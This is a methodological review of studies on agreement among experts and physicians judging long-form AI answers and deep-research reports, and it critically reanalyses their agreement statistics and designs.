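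The researchers attribute the contrast with the contractors to a difference in expertise. In their view, experts can judge whether an answer is true and complete, while people without training rely on surface qualities such as brevity and specific details. This explanation is reasonable, and the comments include examples of it. One contractor faulted an answer for calling pi bonds, a type of chemical bond, the weakest when its sources said only that they were weaker than sigma bonds. The contractor had checked the claim against the references, which required no knowledge of chemistry.

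These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. If every justification counts as an independent observation, a gap as large as 36 against 20 would very rarely arise by chance, but one as large as 12 against 6 would arise more than one time in ten. The justifications are also not fully independent, because a few people wrote many of them. Xu and colleagues do not report whether a second reader would have marked the same properties or agreed on which were decisive. The decisive property can be hard to identify when an expert lists five merits before choosing an answer.

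The groups also judged different questions, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and answers from different models. The *WebGPT* comparisons set answers from a model with web access against answers by people who used the same browsing tool, and both kinds included references. These answers may contain fewer false statements than Reddit posts or answers that a model writes from memory, which would have left the contractors with fewer errors to report.

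The way each group recorded its reasons matters even more. Experts had to write a justification, which averaged 174 words, while the contractors' comments were optional and averaged 46. Longer comments will mention more things. The experts' form also listed factual errors and coverage of the question, two of the properties that experts brought up more often, but not conciseness or specificity, which the contractors brought up more often. Some of the differences between the experts' and non-experts' reasons may therefore come from the forms they filled out.

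The contractors could record factual problems outside their comments. Xu and colleagues report that 590 of the 761 comparisons between a human and a model answer in *WebGPT* had a separate rating for factuality, and all 761 had one for coherence. A contractor who had just recorded that answer A contained more unsupported claims had little reason to repeat it in a comment. Nakano and colleagues had also told the contractors to give unsupported information the highest priority and irrelevant material the lowest. The shortage of comments about facts is therefore poor evidence that the contractors cared less about them.

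The nine properties also overlap. One expert preferred a model's answer on baldness as more complete because it gave both hormonal and environmental causes, while the human answer offered only one theory. The environmental cause it gave was that hair on the sides of the head gets less sun, which is not an established reason for the pattern. An expert who knew this could have marked the answer down for a factual error in the same sentence that made it seem more complete.

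Xu and colleagues also tested whether the justifications describe the specific answers being compared. They blanked out every "A" and "B" in the text and asked T5, a Google language model, to fill them in. The largest version restored 76% of the references in the experts' comments, compared with 28% when the researchers swapped the two answers and 47% when they substituted a random pair. For the contractors' comments, the corresponding figures were 65%, 40% and 54%. These results suggest that the reasons are specific enough for a reader to tell which answer they fit, though this does not mean that they caused the choice.

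### Do the experts really value different things?

Xu and colleagues conclude from the experts' disagreements that judging overall quality is futile, since the value of each property is highly subjective. In their view, two experts can disagree without either having judged badly. Establishing such a strong conclusion would require showing that two experts recognized the same merits and flaws in a pair of answers and still chose differently.

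The study did not ask experts to judge separately which answer was more accurate or more complete, so it has no data on how often they agreed about those properties. Each expert made one choice per pair, and the kappas measure agreement on that choice. The public release of the data by Xu, Song and colleagues, *lfqa_eval*, has fields for separate preferences on coherence and factuality, but those ratings come from the earlier studies. Experts also wrote justifications, 145 of which were about a human and a model answer. Xu and colleagues coded 50 of these and report totals for each property, but they don't compare what two experts said about the same pair.

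Even a full comparison would not show why one expert named an error and the other did not. The second may have missed it, thought it trivial, or had enough other reasons for the choice. Experts were to make comparisons on the form "if relevant", so any of these explanations is possible. A checklist on which each expert had to accept or reject every proposed flaw would have distinguished between them.

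Some of the disagreement may also come from pairs of answers that seemed equally good, because the experts had to choose one even when they saw no difference. Suppose they saw no difference on half of the 80 questions with more than one expert, chose at random on those, and agreed on the rest. Two experts who choose at random differ half of the time, and three fail to be unanimous three quarters of the time, so about 25 questions would lack full agreement. The actual number was 23. Half is a high share, and the printed results don't show that it is right, but under this assumption about the same amount of disagreement would arise without any difference in values.

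Xu and colleagues had the data to check this, since every expert said whether the choice was hard, but they do not report how those replies relate to agreement. If the experts had marked most of the 23 split questions as hard, near ties would be a good explanation. If they often disagreed when both called the choice easy, that would suggest they had different values or had noticed different things. The raw annotations are public, so other researchers could check.

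A more general problem is that the written reasons may not show what caused a choice. An expert who prefers an answer on first reading, and must then defend that preference with a list of suitable criteria in view, can easily produce a respectable reason. The expert who chose the microphone answer may have objected to transverse waves from the start, or may have found the objection while looking for something to write, and the justification would look the same in both cases.

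The agreement figures are too high to support the claim that an overall judgment is futile. Experts in four fields chose the same answer in nearly four out of five cases, though nobody had selected the pairs for being easy. That is too little agreement to settle which of two particular answers is better, but the choices were far from arbitrary. Xu and colleagues also cite the poor results of automatic metrics, the best of which matched 69% of the experts' choices. But a metric can fail for many reasons, so its failure is weak evidence about why two people disagree.

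The study recommends that researchers replace the overall verdict with separate ratings of properties such as factuality, completeness and ease of understanding. There are good reasons to do this, including that separate ratings show what needs fixing. However, the study did not test whether experts would agree more on the separate ratings. The toll-road and sperm-cell cases suggest that experts could disagree about completeness, at least, as much as they do about which answer is better.

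Later researchers changed the task in ways that address parts of this problem. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) had experts in seven fields mark and explain the faulty passages of an answer, because an overall preference does not reveal individual errors. *LFQA-E* (2024) keeps the choice between two answers but narrows what raters may consider. The researchers hired ten people with relevant backgrounds or coursework and told them to compare both responses against a reference answer, then pick the more informative and complete one or declare a tie. Raters could start only after reaching 90% consistency on 35 examples that the researchers had already labeled. High agreement under those rules would show that people can learn to apply a shared standard, but not what they would have preferred without one.

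## Experts ranking research reports

Xu and colleagues showed their experts answers that were a few paragraphs long. Deep-research systems search for sources, plan an answer and write a report that can be several pages long, with citations for its claims. An expert comparing two such reports has to consider the choice of material and the quality of the citations, as well as whether the explanation is correct and clear.

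In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI had two experts rank every set of reports in their main experiment. The experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. The researchers mainly wanted to know how well expert preferences serve as a test of an automatic judge.

### Three reports at a time

The study used five experts from Upwork, who earned about $31 an hour. Four had a Ph.D. and one a master's degree. Four specialized in computer science, and the fifth specialized in mathematics but had labeled computer science material before.

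The questions came from ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 200 questions that real users had asked about computer science. Six systems wrote the reports: two versions of the institute's own ScholarQA, plus Elicit, OpenAI's Deep Research, Perplexity and Storm. Hwang and colleagues put all the reports into one format so that the layout would not favor any system. Two experts judged each question. Each expert read three reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed, which took 45 to 50 minutes per question. In total, the ranking took more than 300 hours of expert time.

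The researchers split each ranking into three pairs, so an expert who ranks A above B and B above C is also counted as preferring A to C. This gives 600 pairs, but they are less informative than 600 separate comparisons because a single difference of opinion can produce two disagreements. If two experts agree that A is better than B, but one puts C first and the other puts it last, they disagree on both pairs that include C.

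The benchmark also has an automatic judge, a Google language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gives each report the average of four scores:

- coverage: the share of the points a good answer should include that the report does include (the paper calls this "answer recall")
- relevance: the share of paragraphs that directly address the question
- citation precision: the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to
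- citation recall: the share of claims that their citations fully support

### What 55% agreement means

In the 55.0% figure, a pair counts as a disagreement if only one of the two experts called a tie. Hwang and colleagues say in a footnote that giving such pairs half credit raises agreement to 82.9%. That cannot be right, because half credit would add at most 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%, even if all of the remaining 45% of pairs were of this kind.

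Two other rules for scoring pairs where only one expert called a tie could produce 82.9%. If the researchers gave these pairs full credit, they made up 27.9% of all pairs, and the experts chose opposite reports on another 17.1%. Half credit would then give 69%. If the researchers dropped these pairs instead, half credit would give 72%. Either way, the half-credit figure is probably around 70%.

The study reports expert agreement as a percentage, without correcting for chance. If each expert called a tie on a fifth of the pairs and otherwise chose either side equally often, two experts would agree 36% of the time by chance, and 55.0% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.30. Tie rates from 15% to 33% give kappas between 0.27 and 0.33, which is "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale.

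Xu and colleagues' experts agreed on 78% of their choices, but they had to choose an answer every time. Hwang and colleagues' experts were allowed ties, and they agreed on 55% of pairs. If they had picked at random whenever they saw no difference, they would have agreed on roughly 65 to 70%, which would narrow the gap between the studies from 23 points to perhaps ten. The remaining gap may be partly because the texts were longer, and partly because several of the systems wrote reports of similar quality.

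### When the systems are close in quality

Hwang and colleagues tested this last explanation by recalculating agreement for subsets of the six systems. They first used the top two and the top three systems, which are close in quality, and then sets of two and three systems that are far apart in quality.

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Experts with the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
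| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| One strong, one weak | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |

The researchers conclude that experts agree less when systems are close in quality. The experts did agree less on the best systems than on systems that were far apart, but they agreed at least as much on the best systems as on all six, even though the full set includes easier pairings. The samples are also small. If the researchers drew the systems evenly, they compared any two in only about 40 pairs, and a gap like that between 55.3% and 73.1% would arise by chance about one time in ten. The evidence is much stronger for the automatic judge, whose agreement with the experts nearly doubled.

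The high agreement on the strong and the weak system (ScholarQA and Perplexity) may show only that the experts preferred the same system overall. They may not have noticed the same things in individual reports or agreed on the cases where ScholarQA did worse. If each expert preferred ScholarQA 84% of the time and made exceptions at random, a judge that always chose ScholarQA would match each expert on 84% of pairs, and two experts would agree on about 73%. Both numbers are close to those in the table.

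If researchers validate a benchmark on a mix of strong and weak systems and then use it to compare only the leading ones, the agreement they found in validation will probably overstate the agreement on the leading systems.

### Ranking systems and ranking single reports

Hwang and colleagues also compared the judge's rankings with the experts' using Kendall's tau-b. This is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

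| | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems, by average result | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Systems, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Single reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The correlation is higher for systems because each system's score is an average over about 100 reports, which cancels out many of the errors on single reports. Hwang and colleagues conclude that expert preferences are suitable for checking how a judge ranks systems, but not how it scores individual reports. The second half of this conclusion is well supported, since a correlation of 0.25 would mean, if there were no ties, that the judge and the expert put 62.5% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by guessing.

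There is less evidence on systems, because six systems form only 15 pairs. The experts' final order was ScholarQA, its fine-tuned version, OpenAI, Storm, Elicit and Perplexity. The judge's order was ScholarQA, Elicit, the fine-tuned version, Storm, OpenAI and Perplexity. The orders match on 11 of the 15 pairs, which gives a coefficient of 0.47. The researchers' figure is 0.40, perhaps because they averaged over two sets of questions. A random order would match at least 11 pairs about 14% of the time.

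Most of the mismatch comes from Elicit, which the judge ranked second and the experts ranked fifth. The researchers suspect their reformatting made Elicit's reports look worse than intended, which would justify excluding it. But they noticed the problem only after seeing the results, so the figures without Elicit (0.70 and 1.00) deserve less weight than those for all six systems.

Even on pairs where both experts gave the same verdict, the judge matched them only 62.4% of the time, so disagreement between experts does not fully explain its weak results on single reports. Changing the judge made little difference to agreement with the experts, which stayed between 51.5% and 57.1% when Hwang and colleagues repeated the scoring with several models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

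### Rating the parts before ranking the whole

In two smaller experiments, the experts rated each report on the judge's four criteria before they ranked it. They marked irrelevant passages as they read. For coverage, they rated on a five-point scale whether the report included everything they had expected. For citations, they picked five to eight central claims, checked whether the sources supported each claim fully or partly, and counted the citations relevant to each. They also rated informativeness, background, organization and flow. With these ratings, a set of three reports took about 90 minutes.

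In the first experiment, the four computer science experts sorted benchmark questions by how closely the questions matched their expertise, and each expert received five. Hwang and colleagues call this the "near-expert" setting, although they gave priority to questions that the experts had marked as within their field. In the second experiment, called the "deep-expert" setting, all five experts each wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The first experiment produced 60 pairs and the second produced 75.

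The table shows how often each of the judge's scores favored the same report as the experts did, first by the experts' rankings and then by their ratings on the same criterion. The bottom row uses the judge's average across the four criteria and, in the last two columns, the experts' average too.

| Judge's score | Ranking, main experiment | Ranking, near field | Ranking, own questions | Rating, near field | Rating, own questions |
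|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 47.3% | 25.0% | 25.3% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 34.5% | 31.7% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 42.3% | 53.3% | 49.3% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 41.9% | 43.3% | 49.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of all four | 51.6% | 65.0% | 57.3% | 66.7% | 58.7% |

The judge's coverage score matched the experts' ratings of coverage in about 60% of pairs but their rankings in only 25%. So the score partly reflected what the experts meant by coverage, but coverage had little effect on which report they preferred. A researcher who had only the rankings might have concluded that the judge was bad at measuring coverage. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge's score on one criterion by asking experts about that criterion directly.

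Rating the parts may also have changed the rankings. In the main experiment, where experts only ranked the reports, coverage matched their choices better than any other criterion. In the two smaller experiments, where experts also rated the parts, both citation scores matched their choices better than coverage did. An expert who has just spent much of an hour checking claims against sources could easily give citations more weight than one who has only read the reports. The experiments also used different questions, so this is only a possible explanation, but it is a reason to be cautious about using detailed ratings to explain preferences that experts form without them.

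The comparison with the judge had a further problem for citations, because the experts chose which claims to check and often chose different ones from the judge. In a follow-up, 15 researchers in language technology and AI assessed 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. When they decided whether a claim had full support, their verdict matched the judge's in 69% of cases. For individual citations, the two matched in 75%. The judge was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements. Hwang and colleagues present these figures as an improvement over the earlier ones, but chance agreement was probably higher in the follow-up because it had two possible labels, while the pairs had three.

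None of these figures measures whether two experts agree on a criterion. In the two smaller experiments, only one expert rated each report, so every comparison is between an expert and the judge or between an expert's own ratings and rankings.

*DRBench Pro* (2026) measured agreement on individual criteria by having two of its ten Ph.D.-level annotators independently label whether a report satisfied, partly satisfied or did not satisfy each item on a checklist. Cohen's kappa was 0.841 over 3,695 labeled items, far higher than in any of the studies of overall preference. But the checklist specified what a report should contain, while Hwang and colleagues' experts had to decide that for themselves.

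### What each expert's ranking followed

Hwang and colleagues also compared each expert's rankings with that expert's own ratings, and found that the ratings most closely tied to the rankings varied by expert. For an expert they call FancyFox, these were relevance and coverage, while for another, WoolyCat, they were citation recall and relevance. The extra ratings, such as organization and flow, also mattered more to some experts than to others. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement over preferences comes from each expert's own idea of what makes a good report.

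This is more direct evidence than the written reasons that Xu and colleagues collected, because the experts rated every criterion rather than only those they thought to mention. It is still weak evidence about any one expert, because the four computer science experts each contributed only ten questions, or 30 pairs, and the mathematician only five. If an expert's rankings had nothing to do with a criterion, the average correlation over ten rankings of three reports would still fall outside −0.4 to 0.4 about one time in twenty. Four criteria and five experts give 20 correlations, so about one of them would be that far from zero by chance.

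The experts also rated different reports, so their rankings could follow different criteria even if both experts cared equally about citations and coverage. Suppose the reports WoolyCat rated varied widely in how well they supported their claims, while the ones FancyFox rated were all well cited but some left out half the topic. WoolyCat's rankings would then follow citations, and FancyFox's would follow coverage. Only a study in which both experts rated the same reports could rule this out.

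The ratings, like written reasons, may not show what caused a preference. Experts rated the reports before awarding medals, so they may have chosen medals to match their ratings. They may also have formed a favorite while reading and rated it generously.

The study makes it plausible that experts weigh criteria differently, but it does not show how much of the 45% disagreement in the main experiment comes from this. It also does not show whether FancyFox and WoolyCat would have agreed that a given report was incomplete or badly cited.

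### Questions near the field and questions of one's own

Hwang and colleagues found that the judge's overall score matched experts' rankings less closely on the questions the experts knew best. The two matched in 65.0% of pairs on questions near the experts' field and 57.3% on questions the experts had written themselves, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.25 respectively. The researchers conclude that the judge can stand in for a researcher with general knowledge of a field but not for a specialist in the topic.

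These numbers do not establish that, though it may be true. The percentages correspond to 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75, and even if every pair were independent, a gap of this size would arise by chance more than a third of the time. On relevance, the judge matched the experts' ratings *more* often on the experts' own questions (54.7% against 43.3%), but that gap could easily be chance too.

The two experiments differed in more than depth of expertise. The second also used new questions, included the mathematician, and replaced Elicit, which the researchers could not access, with a system called Falcon. Replacing Elicit should have helped the judge, since Elicit had caused so much of the disagreement in the main experiment. The new questions may have made the judge's task harder, because experts who ask about their own research probably have a firm idea of what the answer should contain, which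 the judge cannot see.

A follow-up on relevance gives better evidence that expertise matters. For each experiment, the researchers took the ten questions on which the experts and the judge had differed most. They showed the experts 151 passages that only one of the two had found relevant, along with the judge's reason if it had given one. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective.

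The experts kept their own answer only 15 to 17% of the time, both on questions they had written and on questions near their field. They switched to the judge's answer more often on questions near their field, and called the disagreement subjective more often on questions they had written. Their responses to the two groups of questions differed significantly (p = 0.004), but the test treats the 151 passages as independent even though they came from only 20 reports and five experts.

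This result is not surprising, because a specialist has less reason to defer to a machine's explanation. It is more surprising that the experts defended so few of their original answers. Many of their decisions about relevance must have been close calls or oversights, at least on the reports where they differed most from the judge. If experts give up a decision this easily when shown a reason, two experts who disagree may not have different ideas of relevance. The study did not test this by showing experts each other's reasons.

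### Agreement in other studies of research reports

Hwang and colleagues note that their 55.0% agreement is lower than that in similar studies. They attribute this partly to ties and partly to the number and similarity of the systems. Three of these studies illustrate the differences in design.

In *OpenScholar* (2024), 16 experts in computer science, physics and biomedicine compared an answer from one of three models with an answer written by a human expert. They never compared two models' answers. Most of the 16 had also written some of the human answers, but none judged answers to their own questions. Each comparison took about five minutes.

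*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) recruited 31 annotators, nearly all Ph.D. students, to compare answers from two systems. (Hwang and colleagues' summary of the literature gives three.) The annotators could also call a tie or say that both answers were bad.

For *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), more than 70 people with a master's degree and relevant expertise scored reports by four systems on 50 tasks in Chinese. The researchers used these scores to work out which reports the raters preferred, rather than asking them to choose between two.

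| Study | Experts per item | Treatment of ties | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 2, from a pool of 5 | A tie against a choice is a disagreement | 55.0% |
| *OpenScholar* | 1 to 3, from a pool of 16 | Ties allowed | 0.68, or 0.70 with ties merged |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 3, from a pool of over 70 | Ties only where scores are equal | 68.4% |
| Yifei and colleagues | Several in language technology, fewer in other fields | "Tie" and "both bad" allowed, but final labels are one answer or the other | 84% |

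With half credit for ties, Hwang and colleagues' figure would be around 70%, close to the two in the middle of the table. The experts in the three studies may still have differed in how consistent they were. In *OpenScholar*, they preferred the strongest model's answer to the human one in 70% of comparisons and called only 7% ties, so they would often have agreed by chance. Two experts choosing at random at the rates reported for each of the three models would have agreed on about 46% of pairs, so an observed agreement of 68% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.41.

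The *DeepResearch Bench* figure depends less on a few individuals, since nobody judged more than three tasks, but agreement varied widely between tasks. On 13 of the 50 tasks, the experts' scores had a negative intraclass correlation, which happens when scores for the same report vary more than the reports differ from one another. The researchers excluded these tasks when calculating how well their automatic judge's scores correlated with the experts' on each task. The 68.4% figure still appears to include them, since it equals 616 of the 900 comparisons that three experts, four systems and 50 tasks produce.

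The 84% from Yifei and colleagues is the hardest figure to compare with the rest. They use it as the upper limit for automatic judges, which they test against labels naming the answer that won the experts' vote. If they calculated the 84% on the same items, it leaves out pairs where the vote ended in a tie or an even split, which experts find hardest. Only the questions on language technology usually had several annotators, and these produced 68 labels that named a winner.

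The choice of questions also made agreement more likely. Before any expert saw the questions, Yifei and colleagues had a language model rate each one from 1 to 10 for how much good answers could vary, including because of expert disagreement. They removed every question that scored above 4.

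## Agreement on single errors and single criteria

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Hwang and colleagues measured whether two experts find the same fault in the same text. Researchers who evaluate medical answers have come closer, because they often have several physicians rate one property at a time. Agreement in these studies ranges from near-perfect to almost none. It depends on the property and on the unit the physicians judge, which can be a whole answer, a single sentence or an item on a list.

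### Whole answers and single sentences

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, had six physicians judge 300 answers to patients' questions. The 100 questions came from users of a health app, and each had three answers, one by a physician and one each by the language models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The raters came from Upwork and had between 3 and 15 years of experience in patient care. Three of them judged each answer on three properties:

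- correctness: whether the answer fits current medical knowledge
- relevance: whether it addresses the patient's specific question
- communication of risks: whether it tells the patient about risks and contraindications (reasons to avoid a treatment)

Each physician rated the same answers in two ways, in alternating rounds. In some rounds, they rated the whole answer on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". In the others, they rated single sentences, each highlighted within the full answer. Bologna and colleagues picked six sentences at random from each answer, which covered most of the text, since three quarters of the answers had fewer than eight sentences.

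To calculate agreement, the researchers merged the five points of the rating scale into three: agree, neutral and disagree. They compared these labels sentence by sentence, and they also reduced each physician's sentence ratings to a single yes or no for the whole answer. Each property therefore has two agreement figures for judging by sentence. In the yes-or-no version, an answer counts as incorrect if any sentence is incorrect, as relevant if any sentence is relevant, and as communicating risks if any sentence is about a risk.

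| Property | Whole answer | By sentence (two rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

The values are Randolph's kappas. Judging by sentence raised agreement on correctness, sharply lowered it on relevance, and left it low on risks.

Bologna and colleagues had expected judging by sentence to help most where the evidence is in one place. They hypothesized that experts agree more easily on errors located in one sentence than on omissions or on how well an answer fits the question. A physician can compare a single claim with medical knowledge, but relevance often depends on several passages together, and a missing warning is not in any sentence. Support for this comes from one physician, who described the highlighted sentences as tricky because they had to be read in context.

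The relevance figures fit only part of this hypothesis. The physicians agreed about as well on the relevance of whole answers as on their correctness, but they disagreed about whether individual sentences were relevant. One patient asked whether the acne drug Accutane is like an antibiotic and whether it would harm a baby. The physician's answer says in one sentence that the drug treats severe acne when other treatments have failed. That sentence answers neither part of the question, but it helps explain what the drug is. Raters will judge it irrelevant if they ask whether it answers the question, but relevant if they ask whether it belongs in the answer. Essay markers can also agree better on total scores than on the parts.

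To judge risks in a whole answer, a physician has to decide whether it warns the patient adequately, which requires some idea of what the warnings should be. The yes-or-no rule for sentences only requires the physician to check whether a sentence mentions any risk, but agreement stayed low even with this rule.

Some of the disagreement about risks arose because individual physicians were inconsistent in their own ratings. Each physician rated six answers again at the end of the study. When rating whole answers, they repeated their earlier rating 97% of the time for correctness and 86% for relevance, but only 47% for risks. When rating sentence by sentence, the figures were 86%, 64% and 67%. Bologna and colleagues acknowledge that six answers per physician are too few to show which method makes raters more consistent.

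### Few errors to agree about

The high agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks, because the physicians rarely found anything incorrect. When they judged by sentence, the average correctness scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were 0.98 for GPT-4's answers, 0.93 for Llama's and 0.99 for the physicians'. If these scores are shares of positive ratings, two raters who gave positive ratings randomly at those rates would reach a Randolph's kappa of 0.87 with two labels and 0.90 with three, close to the measured values of 0.88 and 0.90.

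On whole answers, the scores were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.78. Random ratings at those rates would give agreement of about 0.68, and the measured agreement was 0.74. (If the scores are instead averages that count a negative rating as −1, random ratings would give even higher values.) Most of the rise from 0.74 to about 0.90 may therefore have happened because physicians found fewer faults, rather than because they found the same ones. A set of answers with more errors would be a better test.

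In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged such a set. They marked answers from five language models as correct or not, and two of the models were right only 14% and 17% of the time. Raw agreement ranged from 80% to 89%, Cohen's kappa from 0.56 to 0.66, and Randolph's kappa from 0.60 to 0.78. The physicians clearly agreed on correctness beyond chance, though less than the figures of about 0.90 would suggest. They agreed much less on how difficult a question was, with an alpha of 0.21.

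### Why the physicians' answers went from 0.78 to 0.99

Physicians' answers gained the most in correctness when judged sentence by sentence instead of as a whole. Their score rose from 0.78 to 0.99, while GPT-4's rose from 0.92 to 0.98 and Llama's stayed at 0.93. This moved the physicians' score from the lowest of the three to the highest.

Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters favored longer answers. The physicians' answers averaged 106 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. Raters may have mistaken length for information, or preferred the models' style. The researchers think judging one sentence at a time gives fairer scores because it makes it easier to separate accuracy from elaboration.

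Another possibility is that the raters counted omissions against correctness. A patient asked what causes ringworm, and the physician's short answer said that treatment usually consists of antifungal drugs applied to the skin. Llama's answer also mentioned treatments taken by mouth, which ringworm of the scalp generally requires. A rater could accept every sentence of the short answer and still hesitate to call the whole answer correct. If so, judging each sentence separately would raise agreement by leaving omissions out of the score, without resolving disagreements about what the answer should have included.

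The method can also miss errors that appear only when sentences are read together. Bologna and colleagues give dosages as an example. Two sentences can each state an acceptable dose even though the combined dose is too high.

### Time and partial judging

Judging an answer sentence by sentence took the physicians an average of 460 seconds, compared with 239 for judging it as a whole. They found it more demanding but less frustrating. To reduce the time needed, Bologna and colleagues tested whether using only some of the six sentences would give similar ratings. Ratings from three sentences had a rank correlation above 0.8 with ratings from all six. The three-sentence ratings varied less between physicians than whole-answer ratings did for correctness and risks, but slightly more for relevance. The researchers conclude that judging three sentences is enough and takes about as long as judging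 the whole answer.

Rating three of an answer's six sentences is reasonable for comparing systems over many answers. However, the three sentences are also part of the six, which raises the correlation between the two averages. Even if the ratings of different sentences in an answer were unrelated, the averages would correlate at about 0.71. Rating only three is also riskier for checking a single answer, because if one of the six sentences is false, a random three will leave it out half the time.

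### Judging summaries in parts

Bologna and colleagues took the idea of judging by sentence from research on summaries. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) reviewed 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words and found that 73% reported no human evaluation of long summaries. Of the 44 with some human evaluation, only 12 gave a figure for agreement. The researchers then tested whether judging a summary in parts makes raters agree more on its faithfulness, meaning whether its source supports everything it says.

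The study used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three raters scored each summary as a whole, and three raters judged whether each of its clauses was faithful. The clause-based score is the share of clauses judged faithful. The table shows the average standard deviation between raters' scores on a 100-point scale, so lower values mean closer scores.

| Summaries | Judged whole | Judged by clause |
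|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Judging by clause brought the scores closer together, but closer scores do not show that raters found the same errors. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and two raters each mark two as unfaithful. Both give it 90, even if they marked four different clauses. Averaging many small decisions also reduces the spread. If raters marked each of the 20 clauses at random with a 10% chance, their scores would have a standard deviation of only about 6.7. For the stories, the whole-summary ratings came from an earlier project with its own raters, so part of the largest difference may be due to the different raters.

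A smaller experiment tests agreement on located errors more directly. Krishna and colleagues altered 50 clauses in summaries of stories, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Raters who could read the whole story labeled 93% of the clauses correctly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. When the researchers highlighted passages of the story that might help, kappa was 0.64 for passages chosen by a program and 0.63 for passages chosen by hand. Half the clauses were wrong, so a scarcity of errors did not lower these values. The kappa of 0.71 is close to the 0.74 that raters would reach if each were right 93% of the time and made mistakes independently.

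The errors in this experiment were clear-cut, and checking the story settled every dispute. Experts judging answers to open questions often have no such text to consult. Krishna and colleagues also limit their conclusions to faithfulness, and caution that the results may not hold for coherence or for whether a summary covers what matters most. They weighted every clause equally, although a wrong dose in a medical summary matters more than a wrong date.

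### Marked errors in ELI5 answers

Experts have also marked errors in the kind of answers that Xu and colleagues studied. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) present HaluQuestQA, a dataset of 698 questions from ELI5, each with a popular human answer and one by GPT-4. They hired three people with a degree in the subject for each of seven fields. These experts marked five types of error and explained each mark:

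- a false assumption in the question
- a factual error in the answer
- irrelevant material
- missing information
- an unhelpful example, analogy or reference

The experts then said which answer was better overall. Sachdeva and colleagues measured agreement on this preference with Krippendorff's alpha for about 15% of the questions.

| Field | Chose GPT-4's answer | Alpha for overall preference |
|---|---|---|
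| Physics | 67% | 0.01 |
| Chemistry | 78% | 0.20 |
| Economics | 86% | 0.31 |
| Biology | 75% | 0.36 |
| History | 91% | 0.52 |
| Technology | 84% | 0.53 |
| Law | 84% | 0.59 |

The average alpha is 0.36, but the ranking of the fields is unreliable because fifteen percent of the data is only about 15 questions per field. With so few questions, three people choosing at random would get an alpha above 0.3 or below −0.3 about one time in twenty. Physics experts may agree less than lawyers, but the sample is too small to tell by how much.

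In HaluQuestQA, the same experts marked errors and recorded an overall choice, but Sachdeva and colleagues give no agreement figures for the marked errors, so agreement on flaws can't be directly compared with agreement on the overall choice. They suggest that the experts' preferences differ because detailed errors are hard to identify. If they are right, the common summary that experts agree on flaws but weigh them differently would be wrong for these answers. Without agreement figures for the errors, neither explanation has direct support.

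If all three experts in a field marked the same answers on the shared questions, someone could calculate their agreement on single errors, but would first have to define what counts as the same error. Factual errors are the easiest type to match, because 87% of these marks covered a phrase or a single sentence. The share was 70% for missing information and 64% for irrelevant material. Missing information is also harder to match because the instructions let experts either mark a passage that needed more detail or label the whole answer as incomplete.

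One answer explained that a trademark protects a brand's symbol or logo and a copyright protects "content", with a rock band's logo and songs as examples. An expert marked the sentence on copyright because it did not mention the wider range of works that copyright covers. Another expert with the same objection could have marked the sentence about the songs, or the whole answer. A program that compared only the marked passages would count the two experts as disagreeing.

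The types of error also overlap. GPT-4's answer to a question about diet soda included the claim that artificial ingredients can contribute to poor health. An expert marked this as missing information and explained that such ingredients do not necessarily do so. Another expert could easily have marked it as a factual error.

In a different experiment, Sachdeva and colleagues come closest to comparing a criterion with the overall choice. They had a language model rewrite answers to fill in missing information. Three annotators then compared the original and rewritten answers for about 50 questions from each of three datasets. Agreement on which answer was more comprehensive averaged 0.83, against 0.31 for the overall preference. On a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, the figures were 0.86 and 0.02.

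People can therefore agree on which of two answers is more complete and still disagree about which is better. But the rewriting was meant to make one answer more complete, and the annotators never judged the original to be more comprehensive. Completeness is harder to compare when each answer includes something the other lacks, as in the pair about toll roads. Sachdeva and colleagues also do not state which coefficient they used or whether the annotators were experts.

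### Physicians applying the criteria of HealthBench

For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians read a model's response and decided whether it met a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, covering 34 criteria. Most cases (a response paired with a criterion) were judged by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

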